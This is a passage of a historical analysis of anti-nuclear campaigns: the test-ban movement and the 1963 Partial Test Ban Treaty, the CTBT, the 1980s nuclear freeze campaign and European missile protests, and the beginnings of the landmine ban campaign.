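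The pressure reached the White House early. On the website OpEdNews, the historian Lawrence Wittner quotes President Dwight Eisenhower telling weapons scientists that the government faced "an extremely difficult world opinion situation". His Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, warned him that the political losses from further testing would outweigh the "slight military gains". These private remarks are better evidence of the campaign's influence than the size of its rallies, because neither man had an obvious reason to exaggerate that influence.

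In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing and began to negotiate. The Western governments at first tied a lasting ban to progress on other disarmament measures, but dropped this condition in January 1959. Testing thus became a separate question, much as the gas ban had in 1925, when negotiators detached it from the rules on submarines.

By late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted the halt in testing to continue. Boyer thinks the campaign unquestionably strengthened public opposition to testing, but he notes that this opposition weakened whenever relations with Moscow worsened. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.

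### The dispute over communists

SANE's members agreed on the demand but disagreed about who should be allowed to make it. Speakers at the group's May 1960 rally in Madison Square Garden ranged from Alfred Landon, a former Republican candidate for president, to the socialist Norman Thomas. Around the same time, Senator Thomas Dodd charged that communists had infiltrated the organisation. His subcommittee had summoned one of the rally's organisers, who refused to answer its questions. Cousins then removed the organiser.

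SANE's national leaders then barred communists from membership. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1961 that they had ended the New York groups' charters in November 1960 and replaced the groups with new neighbourhood committees. Cousins explained that the ban also covered anyone who was not free to criticise other countries by the standards they applied to the United States. Some members saw this as a loyalty test and left. Scott finds that the allegations hurt SANE's reputation and membership, and an EBSCO reference article partly blames Cousins's "confused response".

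The two camps agreed on the test ban. A single demand can spare a coalition arguments about policy, but this one made it harder to avoid the question of who could join. The Soviet government also wanted a test ban, so the demand attracted communists, and opponents could portray everyone else who supported it as a dupe.

Women Strike for Peace handled the same accusation differently. In December 1962, the House Committee on Un-American Activities held hearings on whether communists had infiltrated the group. Dagmar Wilson, its best-known founder, testified that she had no wish to control who joined. Supporters filled the room with babies and flowers, and much of the press mocked the committee. Wilson's approach did less damage than Cousins's, though the comparison is not entirely fair, because her group had no formal membership list to purge and such hearings frightened people less by late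 1962.

### How a comprehensive ban became a partial one

Negotiators spent years on how to detect violations of a test ban. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can detect from far away. An underground explosion causes a tremor, and the instruments of the time could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leaders regarded such inspections as a cover for spying.

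In December 1962, two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President John F. Kennedy that he would accept some inspections. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* puts his limit at two or three a year. The Americans had reduced their demand from about twenty a year to seven. Randall Forsberg, who later made a test ban part of her freeze proposal, wondered why the two sides did not settle on five. But they also disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search and who would be on the teams, so agreeing on a number would not have completed the treaty.

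Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, whom he met in April 1963. In June Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev had rejected a ban limited to the atmosphere in 1959, but in early July 1963 he said he would accept one that also covered space and the oceans.

Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors on Soviet soil, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The negotiators then finished in ten days. On 5 August 1963 the foreign ministers of the three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests were the hardest to verify, and they bothered the public least because their fallout mostly stayed underground.

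### The price of the Senate's consent

Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, could probably have denied it to him. They supported the treaty on condition that the government accept four safeguards:

- an ambitious programme of underground tests
- well-funded and well-staffed weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty
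- better equipment for detecting foreign explosions

Kennedy gave the Senate's leaders his assurances in writing. The Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, had been sceptical. *The Ratification of the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025), a post on the history blog Fascinating Politics, credits the Joint Chiefs with helping to win him over. Supporters also argued that the treaty was to the country's advantage. A speaker in the debate, recorded in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), pointed out that all but one of the committee's witnesses believed the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons.

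On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* records. The treaty would have failed if fifteen of its supporters had voted against it.

Kennedy won the military's support for the treaty, which Coolidge had failed to do for the Geneva Protocol in 1926. But the safeguards that brought the treaty into force were major concessions. The Protocol had threatened the gas warfare budget, whereas in 1963 the government promised the weapons laboratories more work and committed itself to continued underground testing, which campaigners had failed to stop.

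### What changed after 1963

The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China did not join, and France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. Children's health risks fell measurably. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, reports that baby teeth from children born in 1968 contained half as much strontium-90 as those from children born in 1963.

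Testing accelerated underground. The United States carried out about 230 tests in 1964–68, compared with about 150 in 1954–58 and about 150 in 1959–63. The comparison with 1959–63 exaggerates the rise because testing stopped for nearly three years of that period, but in 1954–58 it stopped only for the last two months. Some of the later underground explosions were fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The physicist Bernard Feld, whom Boyer (1998) quotes in *Fallout*, called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster".

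Meanwhile, the American movement shrank. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16 per cent did. The Student Peace Union, which had recently staged the largest disarmament vigil yet at the White House, disbanded in the spring of 1964 after 25 delegates came to its convention. SANE survived, but began campaigning against the Vietnam War to attract members and money. The choice divided the organisation, and Cousins was among those who resigned.

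Supporters often demobilise, or stop campaigning, once a government has met part of their demand. The treaty was probably a major cause of demobilisation here. American ground troops did not arrive in Vietnam in large numbers until 1965, so the war cannot explain why the students gave up in early 1964. Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noticed the change of mood that January. He mentioned the treaty, but also the easing of the conflict over Cuba and better relations with Moscow. In Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, Wittner adds that many activists were exhausted.

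The movement did not shrink everywhere at once. About 200,000 people joined Easter marches in 13 countries in 1962, and half a million did so in 20 countries in 1964. The later decline was steep, though, and Boyer's explanation for it fits how the campaign had recruited. SANE had brought together people who wanted disarmament and people who wanted milk free of fallout. Once tests moved underground, the second group had largely got what it wanted, and people no longer noticed nuclear weapons in daily life.

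### A first step or a safety valve?

Wittner regards the treaty as a successful first step, arguing in Foreign Policy in Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* that it showed arms control was feasible. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, then limits on missiles, and eventually a comprehensive test ban. The world's nuclear stockpile fell from 70,000 weapons to about 12,500. He believes popular pressure was behind much of this, and for 1963 he has some support from inside the government. The Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* reports that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, credited Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling, not the government's own arms controllers, with persuading the president.

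The stockpile figures support Wittner less than they seem to. The number of weapons in the world roughly doubled between 1963 and its peak in the mid-1980s, and most of the fall came as the Cold War ended. The opposing view is that the treaty removed the grievance that had brought ordinary people into the campaign, and that the arms race continued without their attention. Boyer's evidence on public opinion supports this view, as do the test figures.

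A comprehensive ban was probably not achievable in 1963. Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer of inspections by the summer, and the Joint Chiefs had made underground testing a condition of their support. If campaigners had held out for a comprehensive ban, the most likely result that year would have been more fallout.

The safety-valve argument is stronger for the years that followed. The three governments said in the treaty's preamble that they sought to end all test explosions "for all time", but they set no deadline. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed only to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. By then most of the people who might have held them to their promise had left the campaign. Campaigners were right to accept the partial ban, but they had no plan for keeping their supporters once the fallout had cleared.

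### The comprehensive ban

The largest nuclear powers stopped underground testing only as the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992. In late 1993 the UN General Assembly asked the Conference on Disarmament to negotiate a ban on all tests. France and China continued testing during the talks, and both stopped in 1996.

India used the conference's consensus rule to block the text in August 1996, partly because it contained no timetable for nuclear disarmament. Supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), published by an international medical movement against nuclear weapons, calls this an unusual ending to the negotiations. Going to the Assembly got around India's veto over the text, but India can still keep the treaty from entering into force,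 because the negotiators required ratification by all 44 states on a list that includes India.

The American Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. President Bill Clinton had offered six safeguards, and his Defense Secretary and military leaders testified for ratification, according to the Arms Control Association. A similar approach had worked for Kennedy, but he could promise the laboratories that they would go on testing. Clinton had to persuade senators that the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without exploding any. That made a ban on all tests harder to ratify, though Clinton also faced a Republican majority.

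Thirty years after its adoption, the treaty has 188 signatures, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports in *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) that a 179th state recently ratified it. Ratifications are still missing from nine of the 44 named states: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, the United States and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Governments have changed their behaviour more than the legal position suggests. They have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, but only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested since 1996, and no country has since 2017.

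That restraint is now in some doubt. In late 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, is responsible for nuclear tests, and that officials' later statements did not clarify whether Trump meant explosions. Russia also threatened to resume testing. Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

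The most specific American allegation concerns a very small explosion in June 2020 at Lop Nur, China's former test site. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, calls the seismic evidence inconclusive. The treaty allows short-notice inspections that might settle such a case, but only once it is in force. A country can also muffle the shock of a test by setting off the device in a large underground cavity. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with conventional explosives intended to make such tests easier to detect.

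American and Chinese officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss the allegations. On 19 November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China agreed to begin a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement included no steps towards managing those risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

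## The nuclear freeze campaign, 1980–1987

The American disarmament movement regained a mass following in the early 1980s, almost two decades after the partial test ban. Its new demand, a freeze, covered every nuclear weapon but did not require either superpower to give any up. The freeze campaign won almost every referendum it entered and eventually a majority in the House of Representatives. But the United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze, and historians still disagree about how much the campaign contributed to later treaties.

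### Forsberg's "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race"

In 1979 President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to approve SALT II, a treaty to cap American and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers. Randall Forsberg thought it was weak because it still let both sides build their next generation of weapons. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987*, a transcript held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, she recalled being amazed that even this treaty met so much resistance from the right. Carter withdrew it in January 1980, after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

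The peace movement was then small and divided. Some groups wanted to cancel one new weapon, others wanted total disarmament, and Forsberg thought the mixture confused the public. In December 1979 she told a conference of about 600 activists that they could create a national movement if they united behind one demand that went further than cancelling a single weapon, stopped short of complete disarmament, and bound the Soviet Union too. The main groups at the conference already wanted the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons on its own. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that most Americans would support this moratorium if they made it bilateral. A few months earlier she had suggested pairing the freeze with an end to military intervention abroad, but she left that demand out of the speech.

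Forsberg's research institute, the Quakers' American Friends Service Committee and two other religious peace groups published her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* in April 1980. Its central request was that the United States and the Soviet Union agree to a "mutual freeze", under which both would stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft designed to deliver them. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*, a conservative critique, reproduces this request. Forsberg objected to single-weapon campaigns because they were technical and because, in words that Lovely quotes from the Call, they "consist of unilateral measures", so people who opposed a new American missile could appear to want only their own country to disarm.

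The freeze was a simple demand, but a treaty to carry it out would have been complicated. The National Academies' 1985 chapter *The Nuclear Freeze* describes Forsberg's proposal. Both countries would stop producing uranium and plutonium for weapons, assembling warheads, and testing, making or deploying missiles to carry them. They could still repair existing weapons, replace them with the same type, and build new submarines if these carried existing missiles. Aircraft that could drop either nuclear or conventional bombs were an awkward case, and Forsberg offered several possible rules for them, including leaving them out of the freeze.

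Supporters of the freeze argued that its wide scope would make a treaty easier to write. If an agreement permits some new weapons, negotiators have to define those weapons carefully, while a ban on all new weapons needs fewer definitions. Critics answered that negotiators would have to define the boundary between repair and improvement just as carefully. If a missile's guidance computer wore out and the factory now made only a more accurate model, replacing the part would also modernise the missile. The critics probably had the better case on this point, since the negotiators of SALT II and the test ban had spent years on narrower questions.

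On the four measures, the freeze was one demand with a very wide scope and moderate depth. It covered testing, production and deployment, but not possession, use or laboratory research. Each side's obligation depended on the other's compliance, which made the demand less strict than a unilateral halt but much easier to defend in public.

### From three districts to a third of the electorate

Forsberg and the activist George Sommaripa planned to win over peace groups first, then large interest groups, then the general public, and to enter electoral politics only towards 1984. But in November 1980, activists in western Massachusetts put a freeze question on the ballot in three state senate districts. Their leader, Randy Kehler, had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam draft. The campaign's national leaders were dismayed, but the question won 59 per cent of the vote, in districts that Ronald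 Reagan carried on the same day.

That first ballot question had a second part, which called for moving money from nuclear weapons to civilian uses (Cortright 2022, *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*). Supporters in California later dropped a similar request from their own ballot measure. Macmillan's *Calling to Halt*, a chapter on the campaign, attributes the change to Harold Willens, a millionaire businessman who helped run the Californian effort. Polls suggested that the spending clause might lose the measure almost 10 per cent of voters. Willens also had the drafters add an assurance that the United States would verify Soviet compliance.

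Activists from around the country met in Washington in March 1981 to found a national organisation, but they disagreed about the purpose of the freeze. Some saw it as a worthwhile goal in itself. Others, including Forsberg, saw it as a winnable first step that would open a wider debate about militarism. The conference chose to keep the campaign tightly focused on the freeze. The organisers also turned down office space offered by East Coast peace groups and set up their headquarters in St. Louis, because they wanted to reach people who had never joined a protest.

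By March 1982, 159 of Vermont's 180 town meetings had voted for a freeze. Weigel, in *A Long March*, puts the crowd at the Central Park rally of 12 June at between 500,000 and a million. The rally's theme, "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", included the spending request that Californians had removed. The campaign evidently did not need identical wording at every event, as long as the freeze came first.

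That autumn, freeze questions appeared on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the American electorate. Voters rejected the freeze only in Arizona and three localities. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils and at least one legislative chamber in 23 states supported it. Twenty-five national unions and the AFL-CIO, the main American labour federation, also backed it, although organised labour had been fairly hawkish during the Cold War.

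Support for the demand spread beyond the campaign to the Catholic bishops. Wittner counts the Church among the freeze's supporters, and the historian Maar, whose book on the movement Cortright reviewed, calls the bishops its "moral backbone". Their 1983 pastoral letter did not explicitly endorse the campaign's proposal, but it supported bilateral agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons, which was practically the same thing. The bishops could therefore adopt the substance of the demand without joining a political coalition.

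Public support for a freeze was broad but conditional. Polls in 1982 and 1983 found an average of about 72 per cent in favour, but in one New York Times/CBS poll the majority roughly reversed when the question supposed that a freeze would preserve a Soviet advantage. A former canvasser, writing in CounterPunch, remembered that an employee of the nuclear submarine builder Electric Boat happily signed the petition. The canvasser thought he signed because doing so "meant absolutely nothing". Opponents therefore only had to convince Americans that the Soviet Union was ahead, without defending the arms race itself.

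### The freeze reaches Congress early

The campaign had planned to build local strength for several years before asking for legislation. But early in 1982 Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Edward Markey, both Massachusetts Democrats, decided to introduce a resolution. National newspapers and television had largely ignored the movement until then, and Forsberg recalled how suddenly they took an interest. The campaign welcomed the attention, but it had lost control of its timetable and soon lost control of its wording too.

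The resolution that Kennedy and the Republican senator Mark Hatfield introduced on 10 March was already softer than the Call. It asked the two countries to "decide when and how to achieve" a freeze, and it would not bind the president. Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner proposed a rival resolution, which the Congressional Research Service (1982) compared with the first. The Jackson-Warner resolution called for a freeze only after both sides had reduced their forces to equal levels, so the United States could go on building new weapons until then. Reagan endorsed it. The opponents had co-opted the popular word "freeze" while postponing the freeze itself.

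On 5 August 1982, the House voted on a motion by William Broomfield, a Republican from Michigan, to replace the text of a freeze resolution with one that favoured the president's approach of negotiating reductions first. Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590* (1982) records that the substitute passed by 204 votes to 202. If one member of the majority had switched sides, it would have failed on a tie.

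The elections that November helped the campaign, whose supporters claimed to have gained 20 to 30 seats. In December, before the new members arrived, the House voted 245 to 176 to remove $988 million for the MX, a large new missile with ten warheads (Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 751* (1982)). Unlike the freeze resolution, this vote was about funding, though only for one weapon.

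The House took up the freeze again in March 1983 and debated it for 42 hours over six days. Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution* describes how Republicans questioned whether the text was binding, got conflicting answers, and then amended it. The most important amendment, by the Democrat Elliott Levitas, would revoke a freeze if reductions did not follow "within a reasonable, specified period of time". Another protected research and development to keep the American arsenal from falling behind. The House passed the result on 4 May by 278 votes to 149. Both sides claimed victory. The Republican leader, Bob Michel, announced that "the pure 'freeze' has lost", and Reagan, in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983), called the text "greatly improved" but still refused to support it.

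The demand's simplicity did little to protect it from amendments. Most of them sounded reasonable, and supporters of the freeze could hardly oppose verification or equality with the Soviet Union. The amended resolution called for a halt but also set conditions under which new weapons programs could continue.

About three weeks later the House approved money for the MX. Forsberg said that this "just tore up the freeze movement". Many representatives who had voted for a freeze had now voted for the sort of missile it would have stopped, and activists concluded that the earlier vote had been lip service. Some members probably saw no contradiction, because the resolution asked the president to negotiate and Reagan said that he needed new weapons to negotiate from strength.

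### The build-down and the Senate

In the Senate, several moderates disliked both the freeze and Reagan's negotiating position, so they devised a third option called the build-down. Its first version required a country to retire two old warheads for every new one it deployed. A country with 10,000 warheads that deployed 1,000 new ones would have to retire 2,000 old ones, leaving it with 9,000, a ninth of them new. The freeze, by contrast, would have stopped new designs while at first holding the numbers steady.

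Campaigners had some reason to see the build-down as co-optation. It gave senators who voted against the freeze something else to vote for, and the administration soon wrote a more detailed version into its position at the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START). But it was less clearly a substitute than the Jackson–Warner resolution. It included cuts, which the freeze left for later negotiations, and its sponsors sincerely disagreed with the campaign about whether newer weapons could be safer.

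The Foreign Relations Committee could not find a majority for either plan in September 1983 and sent both to the full Senate. On 31 October, Kennedy offered the freeze as an amendment to a bill on the government's debt limit. The Senate voted 58 to 40 to set it aside, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317* (1983). The campaign's allies had expected to lose in the Republican-controlled Senate, but wanted every senator's position on record before the election year. Senators' positions on the build-down were less clear, because the Senate voted 84 to 13 to keep it under consideration on the condition that its sponsors then withdraw it.

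### Disputes over what to do next

At its fourth national conference, in December 1983, the campaign decided to stop asking for resolutions. Delegates wanted Congress to cut off money for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, as long as the Soviet Union also stopped. Negotiations on everything else would follow. This "quick freeze" covered less than the original demand but would have had the force of law. The campaign lost supporters in Congress as a result, because members could no longer vote for both a freeze and the MX missile.

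The loss was not necessarily a mistake, because the earlier majority of 278 had included members who would not vote to stop a single weapon, and their support had been worth little. According to Cortright, Congress cut off money for nuclear tests after several more years of lobbying. Cortright ran SANE, the group founded to oppose nuclear testing, for most of the 1980s, so he is partly assessing his own side's work.

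Some of the campaign's allies had begun to look past the freeze even earlier. A press release in the Reagan Library's files, issued days after the November 1982 referendums, announced more than 500 teach-ins on solutions "beyond the freeze". At one of them, the chairman of the Union of Concerned Scientists was scheduled to argue for a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The coalition's members had agreed on the freeze as a first step, and many hoped it would lead to others, but they had not agreed on what should come next.

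Critics on the left thought the campaign had been too moderate from the beginning. *War without end*, in the anarchist magazine *Fifth Estate*, complained that the freeze left the ideas of national security and deterrence intact. *Calling to Halt* argues, more practically, that the lack of a militant wing ready to take direct action encouraged co-optation and made it easier for national leaders to avoid larger concessions. This is hard to test, because a militant wing might have frightened politicians into giving more but might also have driven away the unions, town meetings and Republican voters.

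In 1984 the Democratic Party's platform included a modified version of the freeze. A Democratic president would start with temporary halts to testing and several new weapons, then negotiate a complete freeze. The party's candidate, Walter Mondale, supported the freeze, as had all the leading contenders for the nomination. Forsberg complained that the Democrats still listened to traditional arms control experts and never made the arms race a main issue. Reagan, who had begun to talk about negotiations himself, won in a landslide.

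Maar thinks the election did "irreparable damage" to the campaign. Cortright considers this exaggerated, because SANE's membership continued to rise. News coverage fell quickly after 1983, and in 1987 the campaign merged with SANE. The combined organisation is now called Peace Action.

The movement lost less of its strength than it had after 1963. Forsberg's institute counted about 5,000 local peace groups in 1986, compared with a few hundred in the late 1970s. But these groups no longer shared one demand. By Forsberg's account, they were discussing military spending, conventional forces in Europe and relations with the Soviet Union. The coalition therefore held together well from 1981 until about the end of 1983, and less well after Congress had given the campaign a version of what it asked for.

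### Opposition from the White House

The administration took the freeze more seriously than its public dismissals suggested. David Gergen, the White House communications director, later said that many officials saw it as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Robert McFarlane, who soon became national security adviser, ran a group with members from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies. He sent officials around the country to speak against the freeze, especially where it was on the ballot. This was a backlash, although the officials were defending a build-up they had planned before the campaign became well known.

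In autumn 1982, Reagan claimed that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest supporters of the freeze. In November he said that "foreign agents" had helped to start the campaign. Asked for evidence, he cited two articles in *Reader's Digest* and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. But the committee's chairman, Edward Boland, said that FBI and CIA officials had found "no evidence that the Soviets direct, manage, or manipulate" the movement, and a declassified FBI report confirmed this in March 1983.

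The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had proposed his own freeze in May 1982, and the Soviet press praised the American campaigners. As with the test ban, a demand that applied equally to both countries was bound to attract some support from Moscow. But the accusations of communist influence did not split the freeze campaign as they had split SANE in 1960. The campaign's bilateral wording, clerical supporters and hundreds of endorsements from local governments made it difficult to portray as a communist front.

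On 8 March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in a speech to evangelical Christians, and urged them to oppose the freeze. Two weeks later, while the House was debating the resolution, he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. Forsberg believed he did this because his earlier attacks had failed to stop the movement, and pointed out that he had not consulted the scientific community or most of his own administration. This is reasonable circumstantial evidence that the movement influenced when he announced SDI, but weaker evidence that it gave him the idea. Reagan had disliked relying on the threat of retaliation since before he became president, and the difficulty of deciding where to base the MX missile had made some military leaders more interested in defence.

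SDI, whatever the reasons for its creation, weakened the campaign. Forsberg admitted that it "somewhat pacified" the movement, since Reagan could now claim that he too wanted to free people from the fear of nuclear war. Because the freeze was a moderate demand, he had already been able to attack it both as too ambitious to negotiate and as not ambitious enough, since it did not cut existing arsenals.

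### The strategic case against a freeze

Charles Krauthammer, who mocked the "strategic vacuity" of the freeze, defended nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. The most substantial criticism of the freeze was that it would gradually weaken that ability. Accurate Soviet missiles already threatened America's land-based missiles. A freeze would have left the Soviet missiles in place while preventing the United States from replacing its own with ones that were easier to protect. It also wouldn't have covered non-nuclear air defences or anti-submarine weapons, so the Soviet Union could have kept improving its defences against American bombers and submarines.

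Critics also disputed whether the two arsenals were equal. Reason's *Nuclear Freeze?* (1982) argued that a freeze would "ratify" a decade of Soviet gains and stop the replacement of large, inaccurate warheads with smaller, more accurate ones.

Supporters of the freeze replied that the United States still had more warheads overall and many more long-range bombers, and that each country could destroy the other many times over. They considered more accurate warheads dangerous because a weapon that can hit a missile silo is useful for striking first. They also argued that a ban on missile tests would make both sides steadily less confident that a first strike would work.

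In the short term, the supporters had the stronger argument. American submarines were hard to find and could have retaliated even if the United States had lost every land-based missile. The critics' argument would have grown stronger the longer a freeze lasted without reductions or limits on defences. The House tried to meet this objection in 1983 by extending its resolution to cover air defences and threats to submarines, but this would have made a treaty even harder to negotiate and verify.

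### The European campaigns against new missiles

In Western Europe the protests focused on particular weapons. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union had begun to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach European cities. In response, the governments of NATO, the Western military alliance, decided in December 1979 to deploy American cruise and Pershing II missiles while also offering talks.

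The *Appeal for European Nuclear Disarmament* came out in April 1980, the same month as Forsberg's Call. Its text, in the Wilson Center's *The Euromissiles Crisis and the End of the Cold War, 1977-1987* (2009), asked the Soviet Union to stop producing the SS-20 and the United States not to deploy cruise and Pershing II missiles. It also made much larger demands: the removal of all nuclear weapons from Europe "from Poland to Portugal", the ratification of SALT II and, ultimately, an end to both military alliances. Under the appeal, each national movement would choose its own strategy. The European campaigns thus had a more specific immediate target than the freeze, but a much less unified programme.

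The European protests suggest that Forsberg's objection to single-weapon campaigns does not always hold. Millions of people demonstrated in the autumn of 1983. They did not need to understand guidance systems, because the missiles were to be stationed near their homes. In a 1980 pamphlet, the historian E. P. Thompson gave directions to the likely British bases. The appeal also covered the Soviet SS-20, which answered the charge that it was one-sided.

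The United States originally planned to move 200 MX missiles around a vast network of shelters in Utah and Nevada. Cortright credits a separate campaign against the MX with helping to end that plan and to cut the number deployed to 50. He may be giving the campaign too much credit, since the missile had many critics in Congress and among military experts. But the reduction was larger and more concrete than anything the freeze resolution achieved.

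NATO governments began deploying the missiles in November 1983 despite the protests, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. Four years later, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated the SS-20, the Pershing II and the ground-launched cruise missile. These included every weapon the European campaigners had named in their appeal.

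### Did the campaigns change Reagan's policy?

Wittner argues that popular pressure forced Reagan to reverse course. In April 1982, a month after the freeze reached Congress, Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He told the protesters, "I'm with you." In the autumn of 1983 he suggested to his Secretary of State, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue he might visit the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf also found, in a 1998 book, that protest had influenced American arms control policy. Maar cites internal White House memoranda in which officials worried about the "accelerating growth of anti-nuclear sentiment".

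These records are good evidence that officials felt the pressure and changed how they talked about nuclear war. They also make it likely that the freeze hastened START, which Reagan announced in May 1982, less than three months after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution.

European opinion influenced the talks on missiles in Europe more than the freeze campaign did. Reagan committed himself to the talks in May 1981, and he recalled, in a passage quoted by the History News Network, that concern in West Germany and other European countries was part of the reason. That November he proposed the "zero option," under which NATO would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The American press had barely noticed the freeze by then. Some of the officials behind the offer expected Moscow to refuse it.

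Some people credit American military strength with ending the Cold War. In remarks quoted by ZNetwork, George Bush said that the Soviet Union "couldn't keep up" with Reagan's build-up, and that the Cold War would have continued if the country had listened to "all those nuclear freezers". Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, observes that historians of Reagan tend to neglect the freeze, while former members have written much of the movement's history, so accounts from both sides may be somewhat biased.

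The INF Treaty gives the strength argument some support, because a freeze would probably have prevented the treaty. If the superpowers had stopped deployments in 1982, the Pershing II and cruise missiles would have stayed in America, but the Soviet Union would have kept the SS-20s it already had. Because NATO did deploy its new missiles, it could trade them for the SS-20s in 1987. This makes it hard to count the treaty as a victory for the freeze campaign, although the treaty came much closer to disarmament than a freeze would have.

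Military strength does not explain the timing well, however. NATO's missiles began arriving in late 1983, but the Soviet position changed decisively only after Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. In February 1987 he agreed to a separate treaty on these missiles without first getting limits on SDI. Wittner argues that Gorbachev had absorbed the ideas of the Western peace movement, and quotes him saying so to *The Washington Post* in 1988. Gorbachev did meet the movement's leaders often, but he had good reasons to flatter Western opinion when he made that remark. His need to reduce the cost of the arms race probably influenced him more.

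Forsberg noticed that the timing was awkward for her own side too, because the campaign was strongest while Reagan was most hostile to the Soviet Union. By the time he signed a treaty, many activists believed they had lost. She thought the movement had made it politically impossible for him to finish his presidency without an agreement. This is plausible, but public opinion could only make Reagan receptive to a deal, which also required a willing Soviet leader.

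The sociologist David Meyer, who wrote his first book about the freeze, has emphasised that Congress absorbed the movement. Politicians gave it hearings, resolutions and a place in a party platform, which turned a demand to stop the arms race into general support for arms control. In *Froze and Reversed the Arms Race, June 12 anniversary* (Politics Outdoors, 2022), he called the outcome "both less and more than what most activists imagined possible".

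By the early 1990s the two countries had stopped testing and were cutting their arsenals, and Wittner concludes that the campaign had achieved its objectives. That conclusion is too generous when judged against Forsberg's Call, in which she asked for an agreed halt in the early 1980s. Both countries kept producing new weapons for most of the decade. The campaign's clearest policy success was helping to push an administration that had resisted negotiations into starting them.

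## The campaign to ban landmines, 1992–1997

The campaign against landmines covered far fewer kinds of weapon than the nuclear freeze, but asked governments to give those weapons up completely. An antipersonnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or child, steps on it, touches it or comes close, and it may stay live for decades after a war. Five years after the campaign began, more than 120 governments signed a treaty banning these mines, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

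### Six organisations and one weapon

In the late 1980s, groups that worked with refugees, children and the wounded kept finding that mines had closed roads and fields and were filling hospitals with amputees. Jody Williams, who coordinated the campaign and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with it, recalls in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1999) that these groups had to reorganise their work around mines and gradually concluded that they had to get rid of the weapon itself.

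Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992: Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Their founding statement was called the "Joint Call to Ban Antipersonnel Landmines", according to Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights. According to *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, a history on the Nobel Prize website, they wanted a ban on using, producing, stockpiling and transferring antipersonnel mines. They also asked for more international help with clearing mines and caring for victims.

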